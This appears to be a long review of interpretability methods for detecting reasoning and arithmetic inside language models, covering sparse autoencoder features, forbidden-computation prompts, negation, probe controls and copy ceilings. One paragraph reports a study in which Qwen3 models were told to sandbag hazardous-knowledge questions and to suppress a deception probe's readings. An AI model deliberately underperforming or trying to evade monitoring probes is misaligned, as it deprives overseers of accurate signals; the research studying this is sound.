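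Counting small effects changes the results more. At a d of 0.2, under the same bell-curve assumption, a random altered passage outscores a random unaltered one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without the weak class, the overall share in the main configurations falls from 74% to 56%, and the range becomes 29% to 75%. In the two Gemma 2 models, between 43% and 56% of candidates responded, but only 8% to 20% did so with at least a medium effect. The claim that most candidates respond substantially to a few words therefore holds for most of the Gemma 3 configurations but not for Gemma 2.

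None of the eight methods inserts unrelated words, so part of the response might come from disrupting the passage rather than from the particular words. Phrases such as "First, I need to" might also prompt the model to start planning, and the altered passage would then no longer be a clean negative. Insertion shows that cue words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but not that reasoning without them would leave it low, because a feature can respond to both.

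### Counterexamples from a language model

Ma and colleagues tested this other direction with a search run only on context-dependent features. When a configuration had more than 20 of these features, they picked 20 at random, so they examined 248 of the 364 in the main configurations.

In each case, the researchers gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the feature's top tokens, some reasoning texts that activated it strongly, and its activation at each token of those texts. Gemini hypothesized what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that contain the pattern without any reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning texts that keep the content but avoid the pattern. The researchers ran all ten through the model under study and measured the feature's highest activation on each.

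The thresholds depend on M, the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts:

- a text without reasoning counts as a false positive if the activation exceeds τ = 0.5 × M;
- a paraphrase counts as a false negative if the activation stays below 0.1 × τ, which is 5% of M.

For a feature that peaks at 600, a text about cleaning would have to activate it above 300, and a paraphrased calculation would have to keep it below 30. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three valid examples of each type. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature as genuine or as a confound, meaning it responds to something that merely accompanies reasoning.

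Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. The 126 analyses from the other eight configurations also found no genuine features. According to an appendix, three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, but the appendix counts 153 features, while the results tables add up to 248.

Feature 4010 in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct fires on the word "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". One of the reasoning texts that activated it works out how many marbles Olivia has if she starts with 7 and finds 2 more. A paraphrase that does the same sum but opens with "Start by noting" barely activated it. The feature also responded strongly to a passage in which someone needs to wipe crumbs off a table, and to another about unlocking a front door. Someone who looked only at the reasoning texts that activated it could easily have called it a feature for setting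 up a word problem.

Other published counterexamples have more doubtful labels. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet in one text labeled as non-reasoning, the narrator needs to hide from the guards, reach a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. In another, the narrator has to figure out which car tyre looks low. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they keep the topic but lose the reasoning. One original text plans an answer about the ethics of AI by considering first the training data and then other aspects, while its apparent paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection. A feature that tracks reasoning should fire on the escape plan and could reasonably not fire on the statement about data.

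For *HateCheck*, Röttger and colleagues had five people label every text and removed the cases where fewer than four agreed with the intended label. In the search for reasoning features, the same language model wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdict. The doubtful labels do not change the conclusion about Feature 4010, whose counterexamples are sound, but they make a count of exactly zero less certain.

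The search also lacked a positive control. Ma and colleagues did not run it on a feature they already knew to track a process, so there is no evidence that any feature could pass. With up to 50 attempts in each direction, a capable language model might find three exceptions to almost any detector. The thresholds reduce this risk somewhat, since a slight dip or rise would not count. Even so, a successful search shows that a feature can go wrong but not how often, which a false-fire rate on a fixed set of prompts would measure.

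### One feature for all reasoning

The strict definition of a genuine feature requires it to respond to reasoning across diverse domains, so a feature that reliably detected one particular step, such as checking an answer by substitution, would fail. The candidates may well have been too narrow to meet this definition. In the two Gemma 3 models, the 100 features chosen on mathematics and the 100 chosen on general questions had only 11 to 32 in common, depending on the model and layer.

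The short texts also favoured candidates that respond to opening phrases. Fifty words are enough for "To answer this effectively, I need to consider", and many of the published features respond to such openings. But that is often too short for a model to reach a wrong result, notice the error and go back, so a process that takes several paragraphs had little chance of producing a candidate.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favour cue words. They treat an activation as the sum of two parts,

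h = a · v + b · g

where v is one fixed direction that stands for the cue, and g is a random vector that stands for variation in the reasoning itself, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. A common type of sparse autoencoder looks for feature values z that rebuild h accurately, but pays a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute values. If the directions in its dictionary are at right angles to each other, the best solution moves every component of h towards zero by λ/2, and sets to zero any component smaller than that.

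Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5, and the reasoning part spreads over 100 directions. The cue has a component of 1, which shrinks to 0.75. The reasoning part has the same total size, but each of its components is typically about 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25. By Ma and colleagues' bound, at most 1.4% of the reasoning part's squared length survives on average. The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue and discards nearly all of the reasoning part, even though its dictionary contains every direction needed to represent that part.

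The example assumes that reasoning is spread evenly over many directions, which nobody has established for a real model. If the assumption is roughly right, the individual features failed because of a weakness in sparse autoencoders, not because the model lacks reasoning. A linear probe might still detect the reasoning, since it can add up many small components.

Ma and colleagues similarly limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by contrasting two kinds of text. They do not rule out features that respond to a mixture of cues and reasoning, or information about reasoning that is spread over many features or stored in a nonlinear form. They recommend using contrasts between reasoning text and other text to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with interventions and counterexamples.

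Steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, does not settle the dispute with Galichin and colleagues. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with each of its top three candidate features, accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. But they added twice the feature's maximum activation, which might disrupt a model whatever the feature represents. A gain would not have proved much either, because a feature that merely makes the model write "wait" more often could improve its reasoning without representing reasoning. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Muennighoff and colleagues, who raised a model's scores on competition mathematics by inserting "wait" whenever it was about to stop thinking.

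More recent work looks for narrower processes over longer stretches of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on chunks of text instead of single tokens, then looks for features that detect five specific relations, including planning, induction and backtracking. Its controls resemble the matched prompts for 84 × 37. They are two sets of rewritten passages, one that keeps the relation without the verbal cues and one that keeps the cues without the relation. The researchers fixed the features and thresholds before running either test.

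A chunk-level feature for backtracking fired on 66% of the passages that backtracked without cue words, while the features from two token-level autoencoders fired on fewer than 5%. The low token-level scores fit the findings of Ma and colleagues, who also used token-level autoencoders. The chunk-level feature seems to respond to more than familiar wording, although it missed a third of the passages. Its value as a detector also depends on how often it fires on cue words alone. The summary score in *Beyond Token Scale* averages the hit rate on passages without cue words and the share of cue-only passages on which the feature does not fire, so a feature that never fires would score 50%.

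## Do-not-compute prompts and whether the computation is really absent

The toy suite labels the prompt 'Do not work out 84 × 37. Just reply "ready"' as a case without multiplication. The label is wrong if some layer computes 3,108, even when the model replies "ready". Unlike a person, a transformer saves no computation by following the instruction, because it runs every token through every layer whether it multiplies or not.

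A detector that gives a negative result on a do-not-compute prompt may be detecting whether the prompt allows the calculation, rather than whether the model performs it. In ordinary requests, the prompt allows the calculation and the model performs it, so a detector fitted on those requests could have learned either signal.

### Telling a model not to think about a word

Most research on forbidden processing has used words instead of sums. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. The measurement needs a vector for each word:

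v(word) = a(word) − average of a(other words)

Here a(word) is the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {word}." At each token of the copied sentence, Lindsey then calculated the cosine similarity between the activation h and this vector:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. As a baseline, Lindsey calculated the same similarity for a set of unrelated words.

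The similarity rose well above the baseline in some layers under "think", but only slightly above it under "don't think". All the Claude models in the study showed this basic pattern. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the similarity fell back to the baseline by the final layer even under "think", so a detector that read only the final layer would have found nothing in either case.

A 2026 replication tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. It used 50 words with 50 sentences each, and its baseline was a 95% confidence interval for unrelated words. Under "think", the similarity exceeded the baseline in every model. Under "don't think", it was close to the baseline and often slightly positive. The gap between the two instructions generally appeared in the second half of the layers and showed no clear trend with model size. *Intentional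 control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a separate replication, also found the effect using sparse autoencoder features and a decoder that turns activations into text. The effect was much more visible with both methods.

Newer models are not always better at this kind of control. In *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the newest model scored lowest in five of seven families, and Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Rune, performed best. A label that is correct for one model may therefore be wrong for another.

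How much of a forbidden concept researchers find also depends on where they look. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B matched prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment" with an added instruction either to include a white bear or not to mention one. Linear probes scored how recoverable each of 17 concepts was, from 0 to 1. At the tokens associated with the concept, the average score in layer 4 was 0.07 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.87 when it asked for the concept and 0.88 when it forbade it. At this early layer, a forbidden concept was therefore about as recoverable as a requested one, though the probe may simply have been detecting words like "white bear" in the prompt.

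At the last token, the effect of prohibiting the concept peaked in layer 3, where the score was 0.67, compared with 0.39 for prompts without the concept. The effect faded in deeper layers, but scores stayed high there when the prompt asked for the concept. A multiplication detector that reads an early layer at "84 × 37" could therefore give almost the same score to a forbidden product as to a requested one, while a detector that reads a later layer at the end of the prompt might separate them. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not intervene on the activations, so their scores only measure what can be read from them.

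### Forbidden arithmetic

These experiments are weak evidence about sums because the forbidden word is in the prompt. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and copy the word forward, which requires no other computation. The number 3,108 is not in the prompt, so if it appears in the activations, the model must have calculated or recalled it.

No published experiment seems to have looked for the result of a calculation in a model told explicitly not to calculate. The closest experiment is in Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They asked Claude models to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction about an expression such as 3² − 2.

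To see which words the activations favoured, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activation there changes the final activations at the same and later positions, and averaged this over 1,000 ordinary prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are the ones the activation would make the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts. When the model was instructed to focus on evaluating 3² − 2, it worked through the expression while writing about a painting: in the middle of the word "crookedly", the top tokens went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven".

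Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as positive if the target became the top token at any layer and position. In the example, the target is the answer, 7, which does not appear in the prompt. The other expressions presumably worked the same way. The table shows the pattern for expressions.

| Condition | Typical wording | Target at the top of the lens |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | (none) | almost never |
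| Mention | names the expression only | on most trials |
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | slightly more often than mention |
| Don't think | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | about as often as mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | much less often than mention, but not never |

If the target is the answer, mentioning an easy expression is usually enough to make these models evaluate it, and forbidding them to think about it does little to prevent this. Quoted expressions would then have the same labelling problem as forbidden ones. Calling the expression irrelevant worked better, so that may be a better wording for do-not-compute negatives. But this may depend on the model or the measure. In the replication on 14 open-weight models, which used cosine similarity, the focus and ignore wordings gave no more control than "think" and "don't think".

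The result does not transfer directly to 84 × 37, because evaluating 3² − 2 is far easier and "do not think about" is a different instruction from "do not calculate". The condition with no instruction also leaves out the expression, so it can't rule out that any arithmetic in the prompt makes small numbers more likely to appear. A prompt with a different expression and a different answer would test this. The difference in difficulty probably matters most. On its own, Llama got almost none of the multiplications in Rune's main benchmark right, so its activations are unlikely to contain a correct product when the prompt forbids the calculation, although they might contain parts of one.

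### How a model handles "not"

Work on negation suggests how a model could obey a prohibition and still carry out the forbidden calculation. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, they compared the scores of two possible next words, such as "frog" and "dog". The models preferred the right word 92% to 97% of the time on prompts without "not", but only 45% to 58% of the time on prompts with it.

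Yet the models did respond to the negation. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "not" shifted the balance towards the word that fits the negated prompt in 95% to 98% of pairs, whether or not that word ended up ahead. For example, if "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points without "not" and by 1 point with it, the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrong.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the negation mechanism begins in the early layers, where attention carries "not" to the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention moves a representation of the whole phrase to the end of the prompt, so that "not gas" favours "solid". Around layer 17, other attention heads act as a shortcut, favouring words that usually go with the negated word. These heads can outweigh the negation mechanism.

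To test this, Zhou and colleagues chose a layer and, from that layer onward, let the last token of the prompt attend only to itself and the first token. Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral 7B's from 45.2% to 65.9%. They reported results from the best layer for each model, so the gains are somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcut explains only part of the failure.

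The negation mechanism mostly builds an alternative instead of removing the original concept. In more than 80% of the examples, attention promoted words related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept, and in more than 30% it suppressed words related to Y. If instructions work similarly, "Do not work out 84 × 37" would mainly promote the alternative task of replying "ready". That could determine the output without stopping the multiplication. Any suppression would make the product weaker than when the prompt asks for it, but might not remove it. The shortcut from an expression to its answer should be strongest for sums the model has practically memorised, such as 2 + 2. These are predictions, because Zhou and colleagues studied negated categories in sentences, not forbidden actions.

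The text around the prohibition should matter too. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that forbidden concepts become more accessible right after an instruction such as "do not mention X", and that the effect grows when longer or related text follows. It traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden tokens. A suite in which every prohibition comes right before the reply would not measure how the effect grows.

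As with quoted expressions, it matters whether the prohibition comes before or after the expression. In "84 × 37: do not work this out", the activations at the expression cannot reflect the prohibition that follows. A good suite therefore includes prompts in both orders.

### Addition in text that does not look like arithmetic

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when a prompt has no visible sum but the model adds anyway. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times. According to Goodfire's account of this work, when the model is asked which month is six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

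Feucht and colleagues found that the model does the addition for all these tasks, and for ordinary sums, in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. The addition relies on the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Groups of these neurons calculate the sum's remainder after division by different numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, and the remainders together identify the sum.

The main evidence comes from moving part of an activation from one prompt to another. If R is a matrix whose columns span the directions that carry the sum, the new activation is

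h = h(original) + R (Rᵀh(other) − Rᵀh(original))

This replaces only the part of the original activation that carries the sum with the same part from the other prompt. When Feucht and colleagues moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model should have answered "February", whatever the question was. Across months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. They also moved the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then printed the predicted sum, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never printed a month.

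They also did this with questions about months that Llama answered incorrectly, such as one about twenty months after October. The correct sum (30 in this example) appeared in 63% of these interventions. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. So neither a wrong answer nor the reply "ready" shows that the computation was absent.

Another example is Anthropic's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is also active in citations and tables. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period had started at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year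 changed to 1998, which confirms that the model was using the addition.

### Checking the label

In the replication with Qwen3 models, researchers told two of the models to answer questions about hazardous knowledge wrongly on purpose, and in some runs also to suppress whatever a deception probe reads. The probe worked as well with the extra instruction as without it. A drop in its scores could have meant that the model had evaded the probe, or that it had stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, in which case lower scores would have been correct. The researchers therefore checked the answers too. Qwen3-32B chose to answer wrongly in 94% of cases without the extra instruction and in 91% with it.

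When a prompt tells a model not to compute a product, the output does not show whether the model computed it anyway. Researchers therefore have to look for the product in the activations, using a method that does not depend on the detector under test.

Researchers should first show that their decoder can find products in a positive control, a set of ordinary requests that the model answers correctly. If the decoder can't find 3,108 there, its failure to find it in a forbidden prompt isn't evidence that the computation is absent. The choice of decoder matters. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe did badly at recovering correct results from a model's written reasoning, while three other types reached 80% to 90% in the best layers. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), the intermediate result of a longer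 calculation became the top-ranked token in only 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, or 63.6%.

A powerful decoder has the opposite problem, because it might do the multiplication itself from the two operands. One way to avoid this is to fit the decoder on text that contains numbers but no calculations. The Jacobian lens meets this condition reasonably well, since it comes from ordinary prompts and is not fitted to arithmetic results. But it only handles single tokens, and Llama's tokenizer splits 3,108 in two, so a test with Llama would need products below 1,000.

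The next step is to compare the product with that of an unrelated pair of numbers. For example, 62 × 49 is 3,038. If s(r | a × b) is the decoder's score for the number r on a prompt that forbids a × b, the comparison is

C = [s(3,108 | 84 × 37) − s(3,038 | 84 × 37)] − [s(3,108 | 62 × 49) − s(3,038 | 62 × 49)]

C cancels out any general preference for one of the two numbers and any increase that arithmetic gives to both. The two products are close in size and share a last digit, so a rough estimate or a last-digit rule would not raise C much either. If C is clearly positive on average over many such pairs, the activations carry information about the particular product. When a prompt already contains the result, researchers also have to rule out copying. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) offers a protocol for this based on minimal pairs.

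Finally, the researchers need an intervention. Feucht and colleagues' method suggests moving the relevant part of the activation from the forbidden prompt into the request "62 × 49 =" and checking whether the model now answers 3,108. Changing the product inside the forbidden prompt may not reveal much, since the model will probably reply "ready" either way. The researchers have to move the activation after the layer where the multiplication takes place, because otherwise they might move the operands and the model would do the multiplication in the new prompt. In calculations with months, Feucht and colleagues could locate this point because moving the input month almost always worked just before the MLP in layer 18, and its success rate fell by about 80 percentage points just after it.

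If the model answers 3,108, it had produced a product in a usable form under the do-not-compute prompt, although it may not have used it there. If the model does not give that answer, the result is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a direction from which a probe could decode whether an addition involves a carry. Changing the activation along that direction did not control the model's answer on 73 problems. The study concludes only that this direction alone is not enough to control the answer, because the model may still hold and use the carry in another form.

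### Four possible outcomes

Once researchers have checked the prompts, each one falls into one of four cells.

| | Product found | Product not found |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | The detector is right. The suite wrongly records a false fire. | Probably a real false fire, for example on the operands or the multiplication sign. |
| Detector silent | The detector missed a multiplication and may be tracking permission. The suite wrongly records a success. | Probably a correct silence, provided the decoder passed its positive control. |

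The wrong labels can distort the score considerably. Let p be the share of do-not-compute prompts in which the model forms the product, h the share of those on which the detector fires, and f its firing rate on the rest. The suite will then report

false-fire rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the model computes the product on 300 of 1,000 prompts that forbid multiplication. A perfect detector of multiplication fires on those 300, and the suite counts them as false fires, for a rate of 30%. A detector that responds only to whether the prompt permits multiplication never fires and gets a perfect score. A false-fire rate of zero would therefore be evidence against the claim that a detector responds to multiplication, since it would have missed all 300 cases.

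Whether not firing is the correct result also depends on the claim being tested. Rune's gates are meant to control calls to a calculator, so they are right not to fire on its 1,200 do-not-compute prompts, whatever Llama computes. The same result would support a claim about multiplication inside Llama only if Llama did not compute the product on those prompts.

Permission and computation can be hard to separate even within one direction. A reader of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* pointed out in a comment that an activation for "bread" may encode both the meaning of bread and its relevance to the instruction. Likewise, a multiplication direction derived from requests to multiply could encode both that the model is multiplying and that the user wants it to. Prompts in the "product found" column can separate the two, because the model multiplies there even though the user has told it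 not to.

Llama 3.1 8B adds when it answers the questions about months, even though they don't explicitly ask for a sum. An addition detector that doesn't flag these questions is missing real additions, however well it scores on prompts that tell the model not to compute a sum.

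## Wrong-operation controls: the same numbers, a different task

A wrong-operation control such as "What is 84 plus 37?" gives the model another use for the numbers, which a prompt that forbids multiplication does not. Because the operands are the same as in "What is 84 times 37?", the control tests three other explanations for why a multiplication detector fires. The detector may respond to particular numbers, for instance because the multiplication problems in its training data had smaller operands than the other prompts. It may respond to any numbers, or it may respond whenever the model is about to answer with a number. In each case, it would also fire on the addition prompt. The quoted and forbidden prompts in the toy suite can't reveal a detector that responds to numeric answers, because the correct replies to them are words.

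The word or symbol for the operation also changes, so a probe that only detects the word "times" would still pass. A suite therefore has to separate the word from the operation. "The gate is open at all times. What is 84 plus 37?" contains "times" but asks for a sum, while a question about 84 rows of 37 seats asks for a product without using the word. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses a similar test for probes that identify steps in written reasoning, such as deduction, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. The researchers listed the words most typical of each kind of step, then tested the trained probes on new passages that contained words typical of a different kind. The probes remained predictive. They also did better than chance on 49 passages full of digits and formulas, so the density of numbers can't fully explain why the arithmetic probe works. This last check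 is rough, because it had only about ten passages for each of five kinds of step.

Researchers can also vary how a problem is written while keeping the operation the same. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) pairs problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22 and writes each in digits, English, Spanish and Italian. An addition detector should fire on all four versions of the sum and on no version of the difference.

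### When two operations give the same answer

A different operation usually gives a different answer, but not always.

| Operands | Greatest common divisor | Remainder | Least common multiple | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 and 36 | 12 | 12 | 252 | 3,024 |
| 84 and 30 | 6 | 24 | 420 | 2,520 |
| 84 and 37 | 1 | 10 | 3,108 | 3,108 |

For 84 and 36, the gcd and the remainder are both 12, so a detector of the result cannot tell the two tasks apart. If a detector fires on the request for the gcd but not on the request for the remainder, it can't be responding only to the operands or the answer. With 84 and 30, however, a detector that simply fires on answers below 10 would look like a gcd detector, because the gcd is 6 while the remainder, the lcm and the product are all above 10.

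The pair 84 and 30 is better than 84 and 36 for decoding a result or for an intervention, because each of the four operations gives a different answer, so the model's reply indicates which one it used. With 84 and 36, the gcd and the remainder are both 12. If a decoder finds 12 in the activations, researchers can't tell which calculation produced it. If they move part of an activation from the gcd prompt to the remainder prompt, the model should answer 12 whether or not the operation moved with it.

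With random operands, the right and wrong operations often give the same answer. If a suite used the least common multiple (lcm) as the wrong operation for multiplication, the two answers would match whenever the operands had no common factor greater than 1. This is true of the toy suite's numbers, 84 and 37, and of about 61% of random pairs of whole numbers (the exact limit is 6/π²).

Some operations also contain others as steps. Euclid's method for the gcd starts with the remainder: 84 divided by 30 leaves 24, 30 divided by 24 leaves 6, and 24 divided by 6 leaves 0, so the gcd is 6. The lcm is the product of the two numbers divided by their gcd, or 2,520 / 6 = 420. If a model used these methods, a remainder detector should fire on a gcd request, and a multiplication detector should fire on an lcm request. Addition is a safer wrong operation for testing a multiplication detector because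 it doesn't require computing a product. Rune's 3,600 wrong-operation prompts avoid this problem because its gates are meant to detect what the user requested, not how Llama would calculate it.

### Early comparisons with fixed operands and fixed results

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) varied the operands, the operation and the result in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, one of the earliest studies of how language models do arithmetic internally. They ran a model, mainly the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on two questions, copied the output of a single attention or MLP block from the first run into the second, and measured how far this shifted the model from the second answer towards the first.

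When the questions had different operands and different results, the MLPs in the later half of the network at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the researchers chose questions with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32, the share fell to 4.4%. The operands still differed, so copying these MLPs should still have had a large effect if they mainly carried the operands. They therefore seem to carry the result. In three other models, the share fell from between 34% and 43% to between 6% and 8%.

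Stolfo and colleagues also kept the operands and changed the operation, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to the product. They found effects in early MLPs at the word for the operation and in the same late blocks at the last token. But changing the operation also changed the result, from 18 to 77, so we can't tell from the late effect whether those blocks respond to the operation or to its result.

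As a comparison without arithmetic, they asked GPT-J to retrieve a number, with questions such as how many pens Paul has if he has 5 apples and 8 pens. The late MLPs accounted for only 8.7% of the effect on this task. In layer 19, which has 4,096 neurons, the 400 most influential for retrieval overlapped by 22% to 23% with the 400 most influential for arithmetic. The overlap between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in number words was 50%, and the overlap expected by chance is 9.8%. The neurons for arithmetic are therefore fairly specific to it, but they overlap with those for retrieval more than expected by chance, possibly because both tasks end with a number.

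### A channel for any numeric answer

More recent work has found a part of the activation that carries numeric answers regardless of which task produced them. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. They studied the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, in six open-weight models.

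A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a weight vector for that token. Dai and Fan took the weight vectors of the tokens that begin numeric answers and used the space spanned by those vectors as a candidate answer channel. They then took one prompt's activation and replaced only the part in that space with the corresponding part from a prompt with a different count.

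Near the last layer, this edit made five of the six models begin the other prompt's answer in every informative case. In the sixth, it made the right digit more likely than other digits, but the model output a non-digit token. Moving everything except this channel transferred no answers, although that remainder made up 74% to 99% of the difference between the activations. When the researchers removed the channel, each model still gave at most 6 of its 20 original answers.

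They then repeated the tests on prompts that told the model to copy a given number or to look one up in a short list. The channel worked the same way for all three tasks and filled at similar depths. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, moving the whole activation reliably transferred the answer at layer 68 and later for counting and copying, and at layer 65 and later for retrieval.

Part of this is true by construction, since moving an activation along a number's output weights raises that number's score. The evidence that the channel is not specific to counting therefore comes mainly from the comparison with copying. If a multiplication probe reads a late layer and its negatives are remarks about the weather, it could easily learn to read this channel. It would then fire on "What is 84 plus 37?" and on the invoice question, whose answer is bay 37. "Repeat the number 3,108" would be an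 even closer control, because it has the same answer as 84 × 37 but the model only has to copy it.

### The copy ceiling

A detector may also be meant to find an intermediate value that the model computes but never writes down. Aur Shalev Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, published in November 2026, gives the example of Maya, who has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and then uses 13. The answer is a + b − c. If a probe can read a + b from the activations, the model may have computed the sum, or the probe may be adding copies of a and b.

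Models can carry traces of their inputs that ordinary probes mostly miss. Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times, sets of prompts that differed only in one digit. At the last token of the prompt, a probe that compared the prompts in a set identified the digit 92% to 97% of the time. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified it only 15% to 23% of the time. Comparing prompts even revealed a colour word in an irrelevant sentence with almost perfect accuracy.

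Shalev Merin's protocol therefore begins with a score that copies alone could explain, the copy ceiling. It works with the last digits of the numbers, which a, b and c stand for from here on. Each digit becomes a list of ten entries, with a 1 in the digit's place and 0 everywhere else. A linear probe on these lists can give each value of a and each value of b any score it likes, but it can only add the scores:

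s = u(a) + v(b)

This is enough to identify either digit, but not enough for many combinations of the two. Suppose the probe should fire exactly when a + b is even. It would need u(2) + v(4) and u(3) + v(5) to be above the threshold, and u(2) + v(5) and u(3) + v(4) to be below it. Both pairs of scores have the same total, so this is impossible.

The accuracy of the same probe on these lists is the copy ceiling. If a probe on the model's activations does clearly better, the activations contain some combination of the digits. The protocol has the probe predict the remainder of a + b after division by 5. It uses 5 instead of 10 because a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd, so some of what a probe learns about the last digit of one would also apply to the other.

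A probe that beats its ceiling does not show which combination the model computed. When Ouro was given a plain addition problem, the probe for a + b beat its ceiling by 37 percentage points at the last token of the prompt, but the probe for a − b beat its ceiling by 46. The model seems to mix its inputs in ways that make many combinations readable, including ones the task does not require.

### The operation swap

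Shalev Merin wrote two versions of each problem to distinguish such mixing from a calculation. In the plus version someone gives Maya b stickers, and in the minus version someone takes b stickers from her. If the activations contain the intermediate result, they should favour a + b in plus problems and a − b in minus problems.

The first step is to remove whatever the copied digits can explain from the activations, and also the final answer where it could confuse the result. The next is to measure what share of the remaining variation each candidate explains. Call this share S₊ in plus problems and S₋ in minus problems. Then

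D₊ = S₊(a + b) − S₊(a − b)

D₋ = S₋(a − b) − S₋(a + b)

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

Averaging D₊ and D₋ cancels any fixed bias toward sums or differences. If the activations are always biased toward differences by 0.003, D₊ falls by 0.003 and D₋ rises by 0.003, which leaves I unchanged. A test with only plus problems could not distinguish a computed sum from a general bias toward sums. Averaging also means that a measure that gives the same result on every prompt would have an I of zero.

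The value of I has to be large enough compared with N, the average share that the needed value explains:

N = [S₊(a + b) + S₋(a − b)] / 2

Under the protocol, the activations count as following the operation if D₊ and D₋ are both positive, the confidence interval for I lies above zero, and I is at least 0.30N. They count as not following it if the upper end of the interval is below 0.10N. Any other result is unclear.

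Shalev Merin set the bar of 0.30N using 420 synthetic null worlds. Each is a set of artificial activations that contains copies of the inputs and a generic mixture of them, but no separate code for the value under test. The mixtures included products of random codes, products of periodic features and the output of a random network. The highest ratio of I to N in any of these worlds was 0.19, and the bar is 1.5 times that, rounded up. None of 420 new worlds passed it. The bar might still be unreliable for a real model that mixes its inputs in some other way.

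In Ouro, just before the model writes the last digit of the answer, the shares were:

| | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Plus problems | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Minus problems | 0.001 | 0.008 |

D₊ is therefore 0.002, D₋ is 0.007 and I is 0.0045. N is 0.007, so the ratio is about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded values), well above the threshold. The activations follow the operation, though the needed value explains less than 1% of the remaining variation.

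Even this does not show that Ouro computed a + b first. The answer is a + b − c, so adding c to it also gives a + b. The model could have found the answer another way, and its activations could contain a mixture of the answer and c that looks like a + b. This coincidence is harder to avoid than the one between the gcd and the remainder of 84 and 36, because it holds for all operands.

### A positive control that the first version failed

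An earlier version of the swap compared the accuracy of the probes instead of shares of variation. Shalev Merin tested it on two-step problems in which Qwen2.5-7B first writes an intermediate value and then the answer. One token before the model writes the value, the activations almost certainly contain it, so the test should have been positive. The operands were combined there, with the probe 25 points above the copy ceiling, but the statistic I was only 0.017, below the required 0.05.

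The reason was that the activations had a distinct pattern for each pair of operands. A probe can use these patterns as a lookup table, learning to match the pair 5 and 2 with 7, with 3 or with a number chosen at random equally easily. Probes read four random functions of the operands with 99% to 100% accuracy, about as well as they read the sum and the difference, so the correct operation could not stand out.

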